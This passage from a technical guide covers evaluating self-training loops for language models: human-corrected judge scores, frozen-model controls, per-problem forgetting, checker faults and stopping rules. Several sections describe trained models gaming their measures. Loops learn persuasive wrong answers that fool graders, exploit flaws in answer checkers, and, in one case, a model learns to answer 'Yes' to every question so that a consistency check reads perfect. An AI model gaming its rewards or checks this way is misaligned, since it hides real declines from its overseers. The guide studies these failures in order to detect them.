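A judge model can grade every output cheaply, but its grades may be biased. Prediction-powered inference uses human grades on a random subset to correct this bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the formula as

estimate = average judge score on N outputs + average of (human grade − judge score) on n other outputs

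Suppose a judge accepts 88% of 10,000 outputs. On another 200 random outputs, the judge accepts 87% and people accept 76%. The judge's acceptance rate is about 11 points too high, so subtracting 11 from 88 gives an estimate of 77%. This estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is, because the human grades measure the bias on outputs from the same source.

A poor judge can still add noise, so developers multiply its scores by a weight λ in both terms. With the best λ and a very large number of judge scores, the variance is 1 − ρ² times the variance from human grades alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human grades.

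| Correlation ρ | Value of one human grade, 1/(1 − ρ²) | Human grades needed instead of 420 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 380 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 315 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 215 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 80 |

A correlation of 0.7 between the judge's grades and human grades only about doubles the effective sample size. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased correction can do better than doubling it if the judge gives right-or-wrong verdicts and is no more accurate than the model it grades. In their experiments, larger gains occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. If a self-training loop succeeds, its model may become as accurate as the judge, and at least half of the human grading would then still be necessary.

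A judge that often agrees with people doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. If a model is right 80% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with perfect graders on 80% of them but provides no information. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and collecting at least 15 human labels. Arawjo also found in simulations that tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is greatest when agreement is almost perfect. Judges tend to favour longer and more confident responses, so a loop that makes its model wordier could appear to improve it.

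Adding judge scores has diminishing returns. Rearranging a formula from Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives the number of human grades that are as informative as n* grades without a judge:

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − ρ²)]

Here N counts all outputs with a judge score, including those that people also grade. When ρ is 0.7, judge scores on 840 outputs reduce the number of human grades needed from 420 to about 280. Scores on 10,000 outputs reduce it to about 220, and no number of scores can bring it below 214.

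When both checkpoints answer the same questions, the number of human grades saved depends on how closely the judge's score differences between the checkpoints track people's. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share saved is roughly the squared correlation between these two sets of differences, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce 220 items to about 165. In the paper's machine translation tests, comparing systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than comparing them on different inputs.

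The best mix of human and judge grades also depends on their costs. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best mix for the version without the weight λ. Suppose a model is 80% accurate, a judge disagrees with people on 8% of its answers, and a human grade costs 100 times as much as a judge's. The best plan is to send 10% of the outputs to people, which gives the same precision as human grading alone for about 60% of the cost. If the judge disagreed with people on 16% of the answers, the judge wouldn't be worth using.

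Human grades are most useful where the judge is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore send each output to a person with a probability proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, capped at 1, and divide each correction by that probability to keep the estimate unbiased. With right-or-wrong grades, an output on which the judge is four times as likely to be wrong is twice as likely to go to a person, unless its probability reaches the cap. Choosing outputs this way helps most when the judge's reliability varies widely. In an example from Kim, ρ² is 0.8 on half of 1,000 outputs and 0.3 on the other half. With the best split of human grades between the halves, 94 grades match 200 without a judge, while an even split needs about 101 by the same formula.

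### When correcting a judge doesn't pay

An auditor can instead use human grades only to measure how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, then correct the judge's results with the formula for graders' mistakes. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and model. Even under ideal conditions, this correction needed fewer human grades than a plain random audit for only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro, a similar exam with images.

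The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging a small Llama model, would reduce the number of human grades needed by about 30%. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would take four times as many human grades as grading without a judge. With a well-chosen weight, prediction-powered inference can't do worse than human grades alone, so these results are a reason to use it rather than give up on judges.

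A judge's error rates can also change when the model it judges changes. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis in which one judge recognised 84% of successes among the shortest third of web agents' attempts, but 18% among the longest third. In their own simulation of four agents, they measured the judge's error rates once and applied the same correction to every agent. The corrected success rates were off by up to 24.5 points, and none of 250 trials recovered the true ranking. With random human audits of each agent, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

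Successive checkpoints may differ in the same way, for example if training makes responses longer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also notes that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction may suit some models better than others. Developers should therefore collect new human grades for every checkpoint they want to compare, even if the judge never changes.

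### Looking repeatedly at the results

Auditing every round increases the risk of a false alarm. If ten independent audits each have a 5% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Limiting the risk to 0.5% per audit keeps the total below 5%, but raises the sample size needed for comparison with a known baseline from 420 to about 780.

The same problem occurs within a round if the developer checks the results as they come in and stops once they seem decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of 3,000 outputs each and recalculated the result after every output. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits, compared with 99.5% for a confidence sequence, which accounts for repeated checks. The confidence sequence's guarantee requires the model to stay frozen, so it applies to one checkpoint at a time.

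An audit that can stop at any time needs more human labels than one that checks the result only once. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, used judge models to direct people towards the outputs whose human grade was hardest to predict. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' responses, their method needed about 870 human labels to narrow a confidence sequence to a width of 10 points. The best competing method needed about 1,100. A developer who checked the result only once could get an ordinary confidence interval of that width from at most about 385 random labels, without any judge.

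The prediction-powered alarm from the previous section can monitor error rates that change over time. It works like Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm but estimates the error at each step by prediction-powered inference. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each estimate used one labelled example and 15 unlabelled ones. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how poor the judge is, as long as the labels are correct and the labelled examples are chosen at random.

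Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction-powered alarm on a small Qwen model answering exam questions, which they made harder from step 200. Running error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm went off at around step 500, and an alarm that used only the labels went off at 530. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the prediction-powered alarm went off at around step 450, about a third less delay than with labels alone. In the image test described earlier, the labels-only alarm went off about 40 steps after the prediction-powered one, while the label-free alarm stayed silent, so having one true label per step mattered more than having a judge. The monitored models didn't train themselves, and running error has the weakness discussed earlier for loops that improve before they decline.

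### Buying labels for training

Developers can also have people correct the training data. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used true answers for 20% of the questions in each batch and majority votes for the rest. The table shows average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Training answers | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
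|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true answers, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true answers, chosen by the new method | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true answers | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Random labels didn't help because wrong votes on the other questions still led to collapse. When the researchers excluded every question with a wrong vote, training became stable, which is strong evidence that wrong votes caused the collapse in these runs. This is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong votes do little harm early in training, since accuracy here also rose at first.

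Wang and colleagues look for the labels that would change the update most. They measure the distance between the advantages computed from the vote and those computed from the true answer, using GRPO's usual scaling, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With eight attempts, this distance ranges from 0, when the vote is right, to about 5.7. In the divisibility example, where four attempts give 70 and three give the correct 60, it is about 5.3. If none of the attempts were right, it would be only 2.8, because the true answer would give every attempt the same reward. Labels are therefore most useful on questions that the model sometimes gets right but the vote gets wrong.

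Because this distance can't be calculated without the true answer, small classifiers predict it from the model's hidden states and the spread and length of its answers. The method also drops doubtful questions that it doesn't label. Dropping them accounts for part of its success, since choosing labels by the true distance but keeping all the other votes gave the four-billion-parameter model only 35.0%.

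Labels collected this way can't also serve as an audit, because the method picks questions the model probably gets wrong and then trains on them. A separate random sample would add little to the labeling cost. For a set of 17,000 questions, a 20% budget covers about 3,400 labels, while an audit needs a few hundred.

### What human audits can miss

The correction for graders' mistakes divides by s − α, where s is the share of right answers that graders accept and α is the share of wrong answers they accept. If they accept both equally often, no sample is large enough. This is most likely in specialised fields where the model has matched or passed the experts.

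Persuasive wrong answers can hide a decline in accuracy even when graders still do fairly well. Suppose graders consistently accept 95% of correct answers, but accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 10% to 30%. The audit would show a slight improvement, with overall acceptance rising from 78% to 78.75%. A loop rewarded by a learned judge could plausibly cause this, because answers that convince the judge may also convince people. Measuring α only at the start would not reveal the problem. Experts would have to regrade some of the accepted answers from each new checkpoint.

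The graders may change as well. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to evaluate models on executives' decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers and that organisations lose access to the original experts over time. A developer can detect a change in the graders by mixing some old outputs into each new batch, without telling the graders, and checking whether the grades on those outputs shift.

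Reusing audit items can also make a model look better than it is, either because graded answers have entered the training data or because the developer chose the checkpoint that happened to score best on those items. Grading the chosen checkpoint on new questions avoids both problems.

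## Held-out tests and the frozen-model control

When a loop's training questions have no labels, the most direct accuracy check available is usually a small held-out set with an answer key. But the average score can hide losses on individual problems, and a careless count of those losses will include many false ones.

### What an average hides

Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 held-out questions correctly before training and 130 afterwards. It may have gained 10 questions and lost none, or gained 40 and lost 30. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that the difference matters because learning one fact, such as a US president's name, doesn't make up for forgetting another. They compared models before and after nearly 30 kinds of further training and counted gains and losses separately. Instruction tuning, for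 example, improved mathematics substantially but caused more forgetting of culture and general knowledge than of other subjects.

A per-problem record shows what happened to each question at every checkpoint. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, use seven categories. Three are for problems that stay right, stay wrong or keep switching. The other four look like this:

| Category | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
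|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Corrupted | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Recovered | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Transient | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The corruption-to-learning ratio compares the start with the end:

ratio = problems that went from right to wrong / problems that went from wrong to right

The ratio of losses to gains is 0.75 in the example with 30 losses and 40 gains. It is undefined if the model gained nothing. A ratio above 1 means that the model now solves fewer problems, which a count of right answers would also show. The separate counts of gains and losses are therefore more informative than the ratio.

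Per-problem records can look alarming even when average accuracy rises. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked a three-billion-parameter Llama model during majority-vote training on MATH-500. They report that 53.8% of the problems degraded and only 0.2% were learned, while average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* also describes some problems recovering and others degrading, and attributes the losses to repeated training on wrong majority answers.

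Lin and colleagues' figures are inconsistent, though. The degraded problems lost 63 percentage points on average, which alone would lower overall accuracy by about 34 points, far more than gains on the other problems could offset. The accuracy figure may come from an earlier checkpoint. The criteria were also stricter for learning than for degradation. A problem counted as degraded if its accuracy started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 points, but as learned only if it rose from below 15% to at least 50%, so a rise from 20% to 100% counted as neither. The researchers had no untrained model for comparison, so they couldn't tell how many changes came from chance.

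Harmon and colleagues use a formula to estimate how many multiple-choice answers go from right to wrong by chance between two tests, but it treats the tests as unrelated. If a model scores 70% on four-option questions, about 10% of its answers are lucky guesses. The formula multiplies that 10% by the 30% of questions the model gets wrong on the second test, so it estimates that 3% of questions are lost through luck alone. If the model is guessing on the same 40% of questions both times, the share that goes from right to wrong is 40% × ¼ × ¾, or 7.5%. It is safer to test the same model twice with no training in between and measure how many answers change.

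### Testing a model that hasn't changed

A frozen control is a copy of the starting model that gets no further training but goes through the same evaluation as the trained model. Any gain or loss it shows is an artefact of the measurement.

Xu and colleagues ran this control on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They first tested it on 200 MATH-500 problems with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. Many comparisons rely on one greedy answer per problem because it should be the same every time. Yet between two evaluations, the untrained copy appeared to lose 9 problems and gain 6, or 1.5 losses per gain. Anyone who saw those numbers after a round of self-training would probably have concluded that training had damaged the model.

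Most of these changes came from batching. A server processes several requests together, and the make-up of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. This changes the rounding slightly, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. On one geometry problem, the copy's two answers were identical for 1,523 characters and then diverged, ending in 180 degrees (correct) and 120 degrees. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed results from 16 to 4 out of 200.

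Chance also affects claims that training has taught a model to solve new problems, which researchers call expansion. A common rule counts a problem as expanded if the original model never solved it in many attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. On 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, the untrained copy failed all 128 attempts on 25 problems. When Xu and colleagues ran the same copy again, it solved 7 of those 25 exactly once each, which the rule would count as expansion even though no training had taken place. On one of the 7, it usually divided by 32,767 instead of 32,768, but used the right number in one attempt. Failing 128 times in a row is consistent with a success rate as high as 2.3%, so an occasional later success is unsurprising.

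Requiring two successes would have removed all seven. But when the researchers compared 11 evaluations of the untrained model with one another, 5.8% of the unreached problems still met the two-success rule. One majority-vote loop's rate of 4.8% had looked like real expansion when compared with a single control that gave zero. One control is therefore not enough to estimate the chance rate, and even four evaluations could have given an estimate anywhere between 2.2% and 9.8%.

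### What self-training gained and lost

Xu and colleagues then trained the model for three rounds, each using 256 problems that didn't overlap with the tests. One loop took a vote among eight of the model's answers and trained the model on solutions that agreed with the vote. Another used *STaR*, which keeps only solutions whose final answer matches an answer key.

To make losses visible, the researchers built a test of 1,163 problems that the original model solved about half the time. Each checkpoint attempted every problem 128 times.

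| | Learned | Corrupted | Ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 145 | 88 | 0.61 | 55.0% to 59.0% |
| *STaR*, with an answer key | 149 | 106 | 0.71 | 55.0% to 60.6% |
| Untrained copy, typical result | 10 | 8 | | |

Both loops raised average accuracy but corrupted over ten times as many problems as chance would explain. Across 20 comparisons, the untrained copy's success rate on a problem never changed by more than 23.4 percentage points. The success rate fell by more than that in 60 of the 88 corruptions under majority voting and 58 of the 106 under *STaR*.

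In one case, the model had to write 199 in binary and subtract the number of zeros from the number of ones. It solved this in 104 of 128 attempts before majority-vote training and in 8 afterwards. In the published example, the trained model still converts 199 to 11000111 correctly but counts six ones instead of five. The wrong answer had become the most common answer, so another round of voting on this problem would have reinforced it.

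Wrong pseudo-labels can't be the main cause of these losses, because the loop with an answer key lost at least as many problems. The losses are better described as a side effect of further training, and they don't amount to silent degradation while the average is rising. They could still matter a lot to someone who relied on the lost skills. The 1,163 problems also exaggerate the rate of loss on ordinary tasks, since the researchers chose problems that the model could easily get right or wrong.

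A held-out test did expose a real collapse in another of their experiments. They trained the model by reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward and tested it on AIME. In all three runs, the model ended up repeating itself endlessly. In one run, agreement among the votes rose from 78% in the first round to 86% in the second, and more of the votes were correct. But the update based on those second-round votes cut held-out accuracy from 29.5% to 9.0%. Neither the agreement rate nor an answer key for the training questions would have warned the developer, because both would have checked only the votes, and the problem was in the update.

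### Separating real changes from luck

Xu and colleagues recommend replacing the single greedy answer with a success rate over many attempts. They then ignore small movements around 50%. With 128 attempts, the margin is

2 × √(1 / (4 × 128)) = 0.088

so a problem becomes "solved" when its rate reaches about 59% and "unsolved" when it drops below 41%. Between those limits it keeps its previous status. On the 200 MATH-500 problems, this reduced the untrained copy's 9 losses and 6 gains to 1 loss and no gains.

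To find out which individual problems have changed, they use a statistical test:

1. Pool every evaluation of the untrained model. Each training run begins with one, so 11 runs give 11 × 128 = 1,408 attempts per problem without any extra sampling.
2. For each problem, compare the trained model's 128 attempts with the pooled attempts, using Fisher's exact test. This gives the probability of a difference at least as large if training had changed nothing.
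3. Correct for testing many problems. With 60 problems and a 5% threshold, chance alone could flag about three. False-discovery control sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and flags the first k problems if the kth probability is at most 5% × k/60.

For example, suppose the untrained model never solved a problem in 1,408 attempts and the trained model solves it twice in 128. If training made no difference, the chance that both successes would fall among those 128 attempts is (128 × 127) / (1,536 × 1,535), or 0.7%. That is low enough to count only if at least eight other problems have evidence as strong. If the trained model solved the problem only once, the chance would be 8.3%, which is never low enough.

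The researchers checked the procedure by treating each of the 11 evaluations of the original model in turn as if it came from a trained model, and the procedure flagged nothing. They then applied it to 22 AIME problems that the original model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Training on a stronger model's solutions improved 8 to 11 of these problems, while the self-training methods improved 0 to 2. This fits the view that self-training mostly sharpens what a model can already do. However, on the ten problems that the original model had never solved, the difference could be due to chance.

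They used this test only to look for improvements. A developer looking for degradation would instead test for a fall in success rate, which should work just as well on problems the starting model often solved.

Judging a method also requires several runs with different random seeds, which control details such as the order of the training data. On 175 problems from the larger test, three majority-vote runs had ratios of 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points in the first run and fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points in the other two. A developer checking whether one particular run got worse doesn't need extra seeds, but can't assume the next run will go the same way.

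The full evaluation of 1,163 problems took about 600,000 generated answers per loop, and the whole study cost about $3,200. Fewer answers may be enough to detect large effects. When the researchers used only 16 of the 128 attempts, they still found 69 corrupted problems with majority voting and only 7 with the untrained copy.

### Faults in the measuring code

A frozen control reveals random variation, but it can miss measurement faults that appear only when the model's style changes. In the study by Xu and colleagues, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions began writing longer answers. The share that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round, and the grader marked unfinished answers wrong. By the end, this model had 177 corrupted problems, the most of any in the study. Yet among finished answers, accuracy had risen from 65.6% to 84.5%. That figure may be too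 favourable, since answers to easier problems are more likely to finish within the limit, but the apparent damage was clearly exaggerated. The frozen control couldn't have revealed this because its answers never got longer. Logging the share of unfinished answers at every checkpoint would reveal it and takes no extra effort.

Answer checkers are another source of error. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied metamorphic testing to four common checkers by rewriting correct answers in equivalent forms. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two settings of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. For the library's default setting, 93% of the failures involved spaces or punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Another checker wrongly accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, because it tolerated differences of up to 0.01%.

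Models don't produce all these forms equally often, so Xin's figures aren't error rates for ordinary use. But wrongly rejected answers are common in practice. *TinyV* (2025) examined about 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong, and language models judged 38.5% of them to be correct.

An answer checker does limited harm to comparisons if it is equally strict with every checkpoint, but a change in how the model writes can alter how often the checker makes mistakes. If training teaches the model to end answers with a full stop, and the checker rejects answers written that way, the model's score could fall sharply without any loss of ability. If the same checker also supplies training rewards, the score can rise without any gain in ability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that a model can learn to trigger or avoid errors that depend on features of its response,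 but not errors that occur at random.

Random errors distort per-problem records in a different way, since each error can look like a gain or a loss. Some graders take the last number in a response when they can't find a clearly marked answer. Xu and colleagues rejected this rule after finding that it had supplied 78% of the answers in one pilot run, many of them from unfinished reasoning.

The answer key can also be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit of tests for AI-written software that found 28 defects in the graders, 24 of which caused correct work to be rejected. In one case, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference answer, which used a scale factor that the instructions never mentioned. When several models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, a person should check the key.

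Errors in training code are harder to find. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports one in TRL, a widely used library for training language models. Under one setting of TRL's GRPO code, a calculation for the KL penalty used an average over the whole response instead of a separate value for each token. Loss and reward looked normal, and a contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with a published specification. A held-out test would still have measured the resulting models correctly, but it couldn't have identified the cause of any degradation. The error may have affected few runs, since Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a recipe for that setting with the KL penalty switched off. Bajaj doesn't estimate how much harm the error did.

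### Where held-out tests fall short

A test is contaminated if the model has already seen its questions or answers in training. Contamination makes a model look better than it is, and neither the loss nor the benchmark score reveals it. MATH-500 is old enough that most current models have probably seen it. AIME 2026 took place after the data cut-off of Qwen3-8B, so Xu and colleagues reported some of its results separately. Keeping the test out of the loop's own training data is easier. Xu and colleagues compared problem identifiers and the text of every question to make sure nothing overlapped.

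Even a large gain on a familiar benchmark may be weak evidence that the training signal is useful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work in which random rewards produced large gains on MATH-500 because of a bias in GRPO's clipping rule. It also lists unequal computing budgets and extra attempts per question among the causes of inflated results.

A test can be too easy or too hard to show losses. On MATH-500, where Qwen3-8B already solved about 170 of the 200 problems, majority-vote training corrupted only 2, compared with a typical 1 for the untrained copy. A problem that falls from 100% to 65% success still counts as solved, so on easy tests it is better to track success rates. AIME was too hard. Xu and colleagues had predicted heavy losses when the model trained directly on AIME questions, where only 26% to 30% of its majority votes were correct. They found none, because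 the model had solved only 8 of the 60 problems before training.

The best test for detecting losses has many problems that the starting model solves somewhat more than half the time. Developers can find these problems with a few attempts at each, but they should then measure the starting success rates again with new attempts. Some problems are selected because of lucky or unlucky early results, and if developers reused those results as the baseline, the problems' return to their normal success rates would look like an effect of training.

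Held-out questions may also differ from the loop's real task. A mathematics test won't show that a model has become worse at giving medical advice. Small additional tests don't reliably detect such changes. Xu and colleagues checked whether self-training made their model less likely to refuse harmful requests. With 10 prompts, refusals seemed to fall by 10 percentage points in the *STaR* model. With 50 prompts, three tests of the same majority-vote model gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points.

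Choosing checkpoints by their scores on a held-out test makes the test less reliable, just as it does with an audit sample. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and chance moves each one's score by about 2 points, independently of the others. The highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Adjusting the learning rate or returning to an earlier checkpoint whenever the score drops has a similar effect, because the developer gradually fits the loop to the test's questions.

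A developer can keep some questions fresh by dividing them into two sets, using one to choose checkpoints and settings and the other only to grade the final choice. If that grade leads the developer to choose again, the next final check needs new questions.

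## Combining signals and deciding when to stop

A developer can run several of these checks on every checkpoint. After a round, entropy might have fallen, the violation rate on paraphrase tests might have held steady, and disagreement with an outside model might have risen slightly. The developer still has to decide whether to train for another round.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a developer watches five signals, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a healthy round, independently of the others. The chance of no false alarm in a healthy round is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so 23% of healthy rounds have at least one. Over ten healthy rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

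Real signals usually overlap, so the combined rate would fall between 5% per round, if all five always went off together, and 25%, if no two ever did. At 5%, four of the signals would be redundant.

Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss many more declines. Keeping the total false-alarm risk over ten rounds near 5% allows each of the 50 tests a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%. If a signal's scores follow a bell curve and it catches 80% of declines at a 5% false-alarm rate, it would catch only about 27% at a 0.1% rate.

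### Comparing rules

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Each of the five signals goes off in 5% of healthy rounds and in 40% of rounds during a visible decline. In a hidden decline, the model settles on confident, consistent errors, and the signals go off no more often than in healthy rounds.

Some of the rules use an audit that compares the current checkpoint with the best earlier one on 360 new questions. With that sample, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 80% to 75% in the earlier example and a 1% chance of a false alarm. A rule misses a decline if it hasn't stopped the loop after five declining rounds.

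| Rule for stopping | Healthy ten-round runs stopped | Average rounds to catch a visible decline | Visible declines missed | Hidden declines missed | Questions graded over ten healthy rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any signal | 92% | 1.1 | Under 0.1% | 28% | 0 |
| Three of the five signals | 1% | 3.2 | 15% | 99% | 0 |
| All five signals | Under 0.1% | 98 | 95% | Over 99% | 0 |
| Any signal, confirmed by an audit | 2% | 1.4 | 0.1% | 37% | 810 |
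| The same, plus audits of a random third of quiet rounds | 5% | 1.3 | Under 0.1% | 9% | 1,740 |
| Audit every round | 10% | 1.3 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3,600 |

Using easily computed signals to trigger audits works well for visible declines and requires less than a quarter of the grading needed to audit every round. It catches hidden declines only when a false alarm triggers an audit. Random audits fix most of this weakness but require about twice as much grading, which seems the best compromise unless people rely on the model's output every round.

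The example assumes the signals miss visible declines independently, which is too generous. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested two families of leading models on financial questions, varying each question in several ways. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variation. Any signal based on agreement would therefore have missed almost half of the errors. A fourth agreement-based signal would add little to three others, but an outside model or a counting relation might add more.

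Different failures can also push the same signal in opposite directions. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models for ten passes through 7,500 mathematics problems with several label-free rewards. With self-certainty as the reward, the model repeated itself confidently, its entropy vanished and its KL divergence jumped. With a reward for agreement between paraphrases, entropy rose. With majority voting, accuracy fell almost to zero while KL divergence stayed low. A rule requiring both low entropy and high KL divergence would have caught only the self-certainty run.

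The number of different final answers to a batch of unrelated questions was a more direct sign of degradation in their experiments. It dropped quickly as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave the same answer to whole batches. Developers can count answers with almost no computation, but the count gave no clear warning before accuracy fell.

A developer should also check that a signal points the same way in every run before combining it with others. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) examined a score for choosing among checkpoints of models that learn to predict an environment. Within single runs, the score's correlation with actual performance ranged from −0.71 to +0.79, and both positive and negative correlations occurred among healthy runs and among collapsing ones.

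### A combined rule tested on agents

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a combined rule on language-model agents, most of which did household tasks in a text simulator. The agents earned a reward for completing a task and a much smaller one for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed mainly in their prediction reward, and GRPO's scaling gave those small differences as much weight as differences in the task reward. The agents learned to repeat familiar actions, which made their surroundings easy to predict, and their success rate fell to zero.

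The alarm goes off once a run has met three conditions:

- Entropy has declined.
- Prediction accuracy has reached 95%.
- Episode length has reached 95% of the maximum.

Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, froze them, and applied the rule once to fourteen other runs. It flagged all three that collapsed, 73, 53 and 13 steps before success fell to almost nothing and stayed there. It also flagged one of the eleven that didn't collapse, but that run later scored below the baseline, so the alarm may not have been entirely false.

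Entropy alone would have done worse. In one healthy run, it fell to 0.04 just before the success rate rose from 28% to 59%.

If the alarms were unrelated to collapse, all three collapses would be among the four flagged runs only about 1% of the time. The rule therefore probably does detect something, but the test is too small to estimate its error rates precisely. Using one-sided 95% limits, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% (three of three collapses detected), and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 36% (one false alarm in eleven healthy runs). Two of those healthy runs had also helped inspire the rule, so only nine are independent of it.

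The three collapsed runs were close variants of one setup, differing in the number of attempts per group or the size of the small reward. Wang did not apply the rule to five collapsed runs that finished later. Two runs of a larger model collapsed without their episodes reaching the maximum length, so the rule could not have detected them.

The rule would also need changes for a self-training loop, because these agents learned from true task outcomes. An agent that uses all its steps has usually failed to finish, so the length condition is nearly a direct measure of failure. The closest equivalent on math problems is the share of responses that hit the length limit without a final answer.

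### Thresholds from experience

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, suggests simpler limits, drawn from training models on one or a few graphics processors.

| Signal | Suggested limit |
|---|---|
| Entropy per token | Intervene after about 10 consecutive steps below 0.10 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | About 0.5 |
| Gradient norm, the size of the proposed update | Cap at 1.0 |

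These come from one practitioner's experience, not a controlled test. Verma calls them starting points and advises developers to measure their own.

The entropy limit would have stopped some good runs, such as Jin and colleagues' standard GRPO run, which ended with an entropy of 0.018 and had the highest accuracy of the four variants compared earlier. How well the KL limit works depends on the reference model. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop whose internal reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 while its scores on agent tasks collapsed. KL divergence was a poor stopping criterion there because the loop measured it from the previous checkpoint, so it didn't show the total drift from the original model.

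Verma also estimates that most failing runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. This estimate doesn't apply to silent degradation, where the reward curve may never break. The advice to set every limit before the run begins still applies, because it is easy to explain away an alarm after seeing it.

### Why optimised signals stop working as checks

Any of these signals can lose its value if the loop trains on it, which is an example of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the law to Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later generalized the law to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

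Training on paraphrase agreement, for example, also rewards a model for ignoring the question. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained a chest X-ray model only to give matching answers to paraphrased yes-or-no questions. It learned to answer "Yes" every time. Half of the test questions had the answer "no", so the half-violation bound would have changed as follows:

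| | Before training | After training on agreement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases with different answers | 14.6% | 0% |
| Lower limit on error | 7.3% | 0% |
| True error | 15.8% | 50% |

A developer using the paraphrase test as a check would have seen a perfect result.

Paraphrase agreement can still be a useful reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the vote's accuracy stayed stable under a method based on it but fell sharply under plain majority voting. When Ye and colleagues compared the best checkpoints of the two methods, paraphrase agreement was ahead by 2.1 points on one model and slightly behind on two others. But even where rewarding agreement improves training, agreement no longer provides independent evidence that training is working, because the loop now produces high agreement in both good and bad runs.

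Entropy has the same problem. When a loop rewards low entropy, as with two of the rewards He and colleagues tested, a low-entropy alarm would go off in almost any run, including the good ones. A diversity bonus raises entropy and can keep the alarm from going off without preserving accuracy, as it did in Ding's small Transformer. Self-certainty, which also rewards concentrated predictions, led to collapse or worse performance in all three pairings of model and subject that *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes. Majority voting remained stable in only one, a mathematics model trained on mathematics.

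Choosing checkpoints by a signal is a mild form of optimisation. Part of the top checkpoint's lead is luck, as it is when checkpoints are chosen by their scores on a held-out test. If the signal's errors vary as much as the checkpoints' true accuracy, only about half of the lead is real. The developer therefore needs a different measurement to judge how good the chosen checkpoint is.

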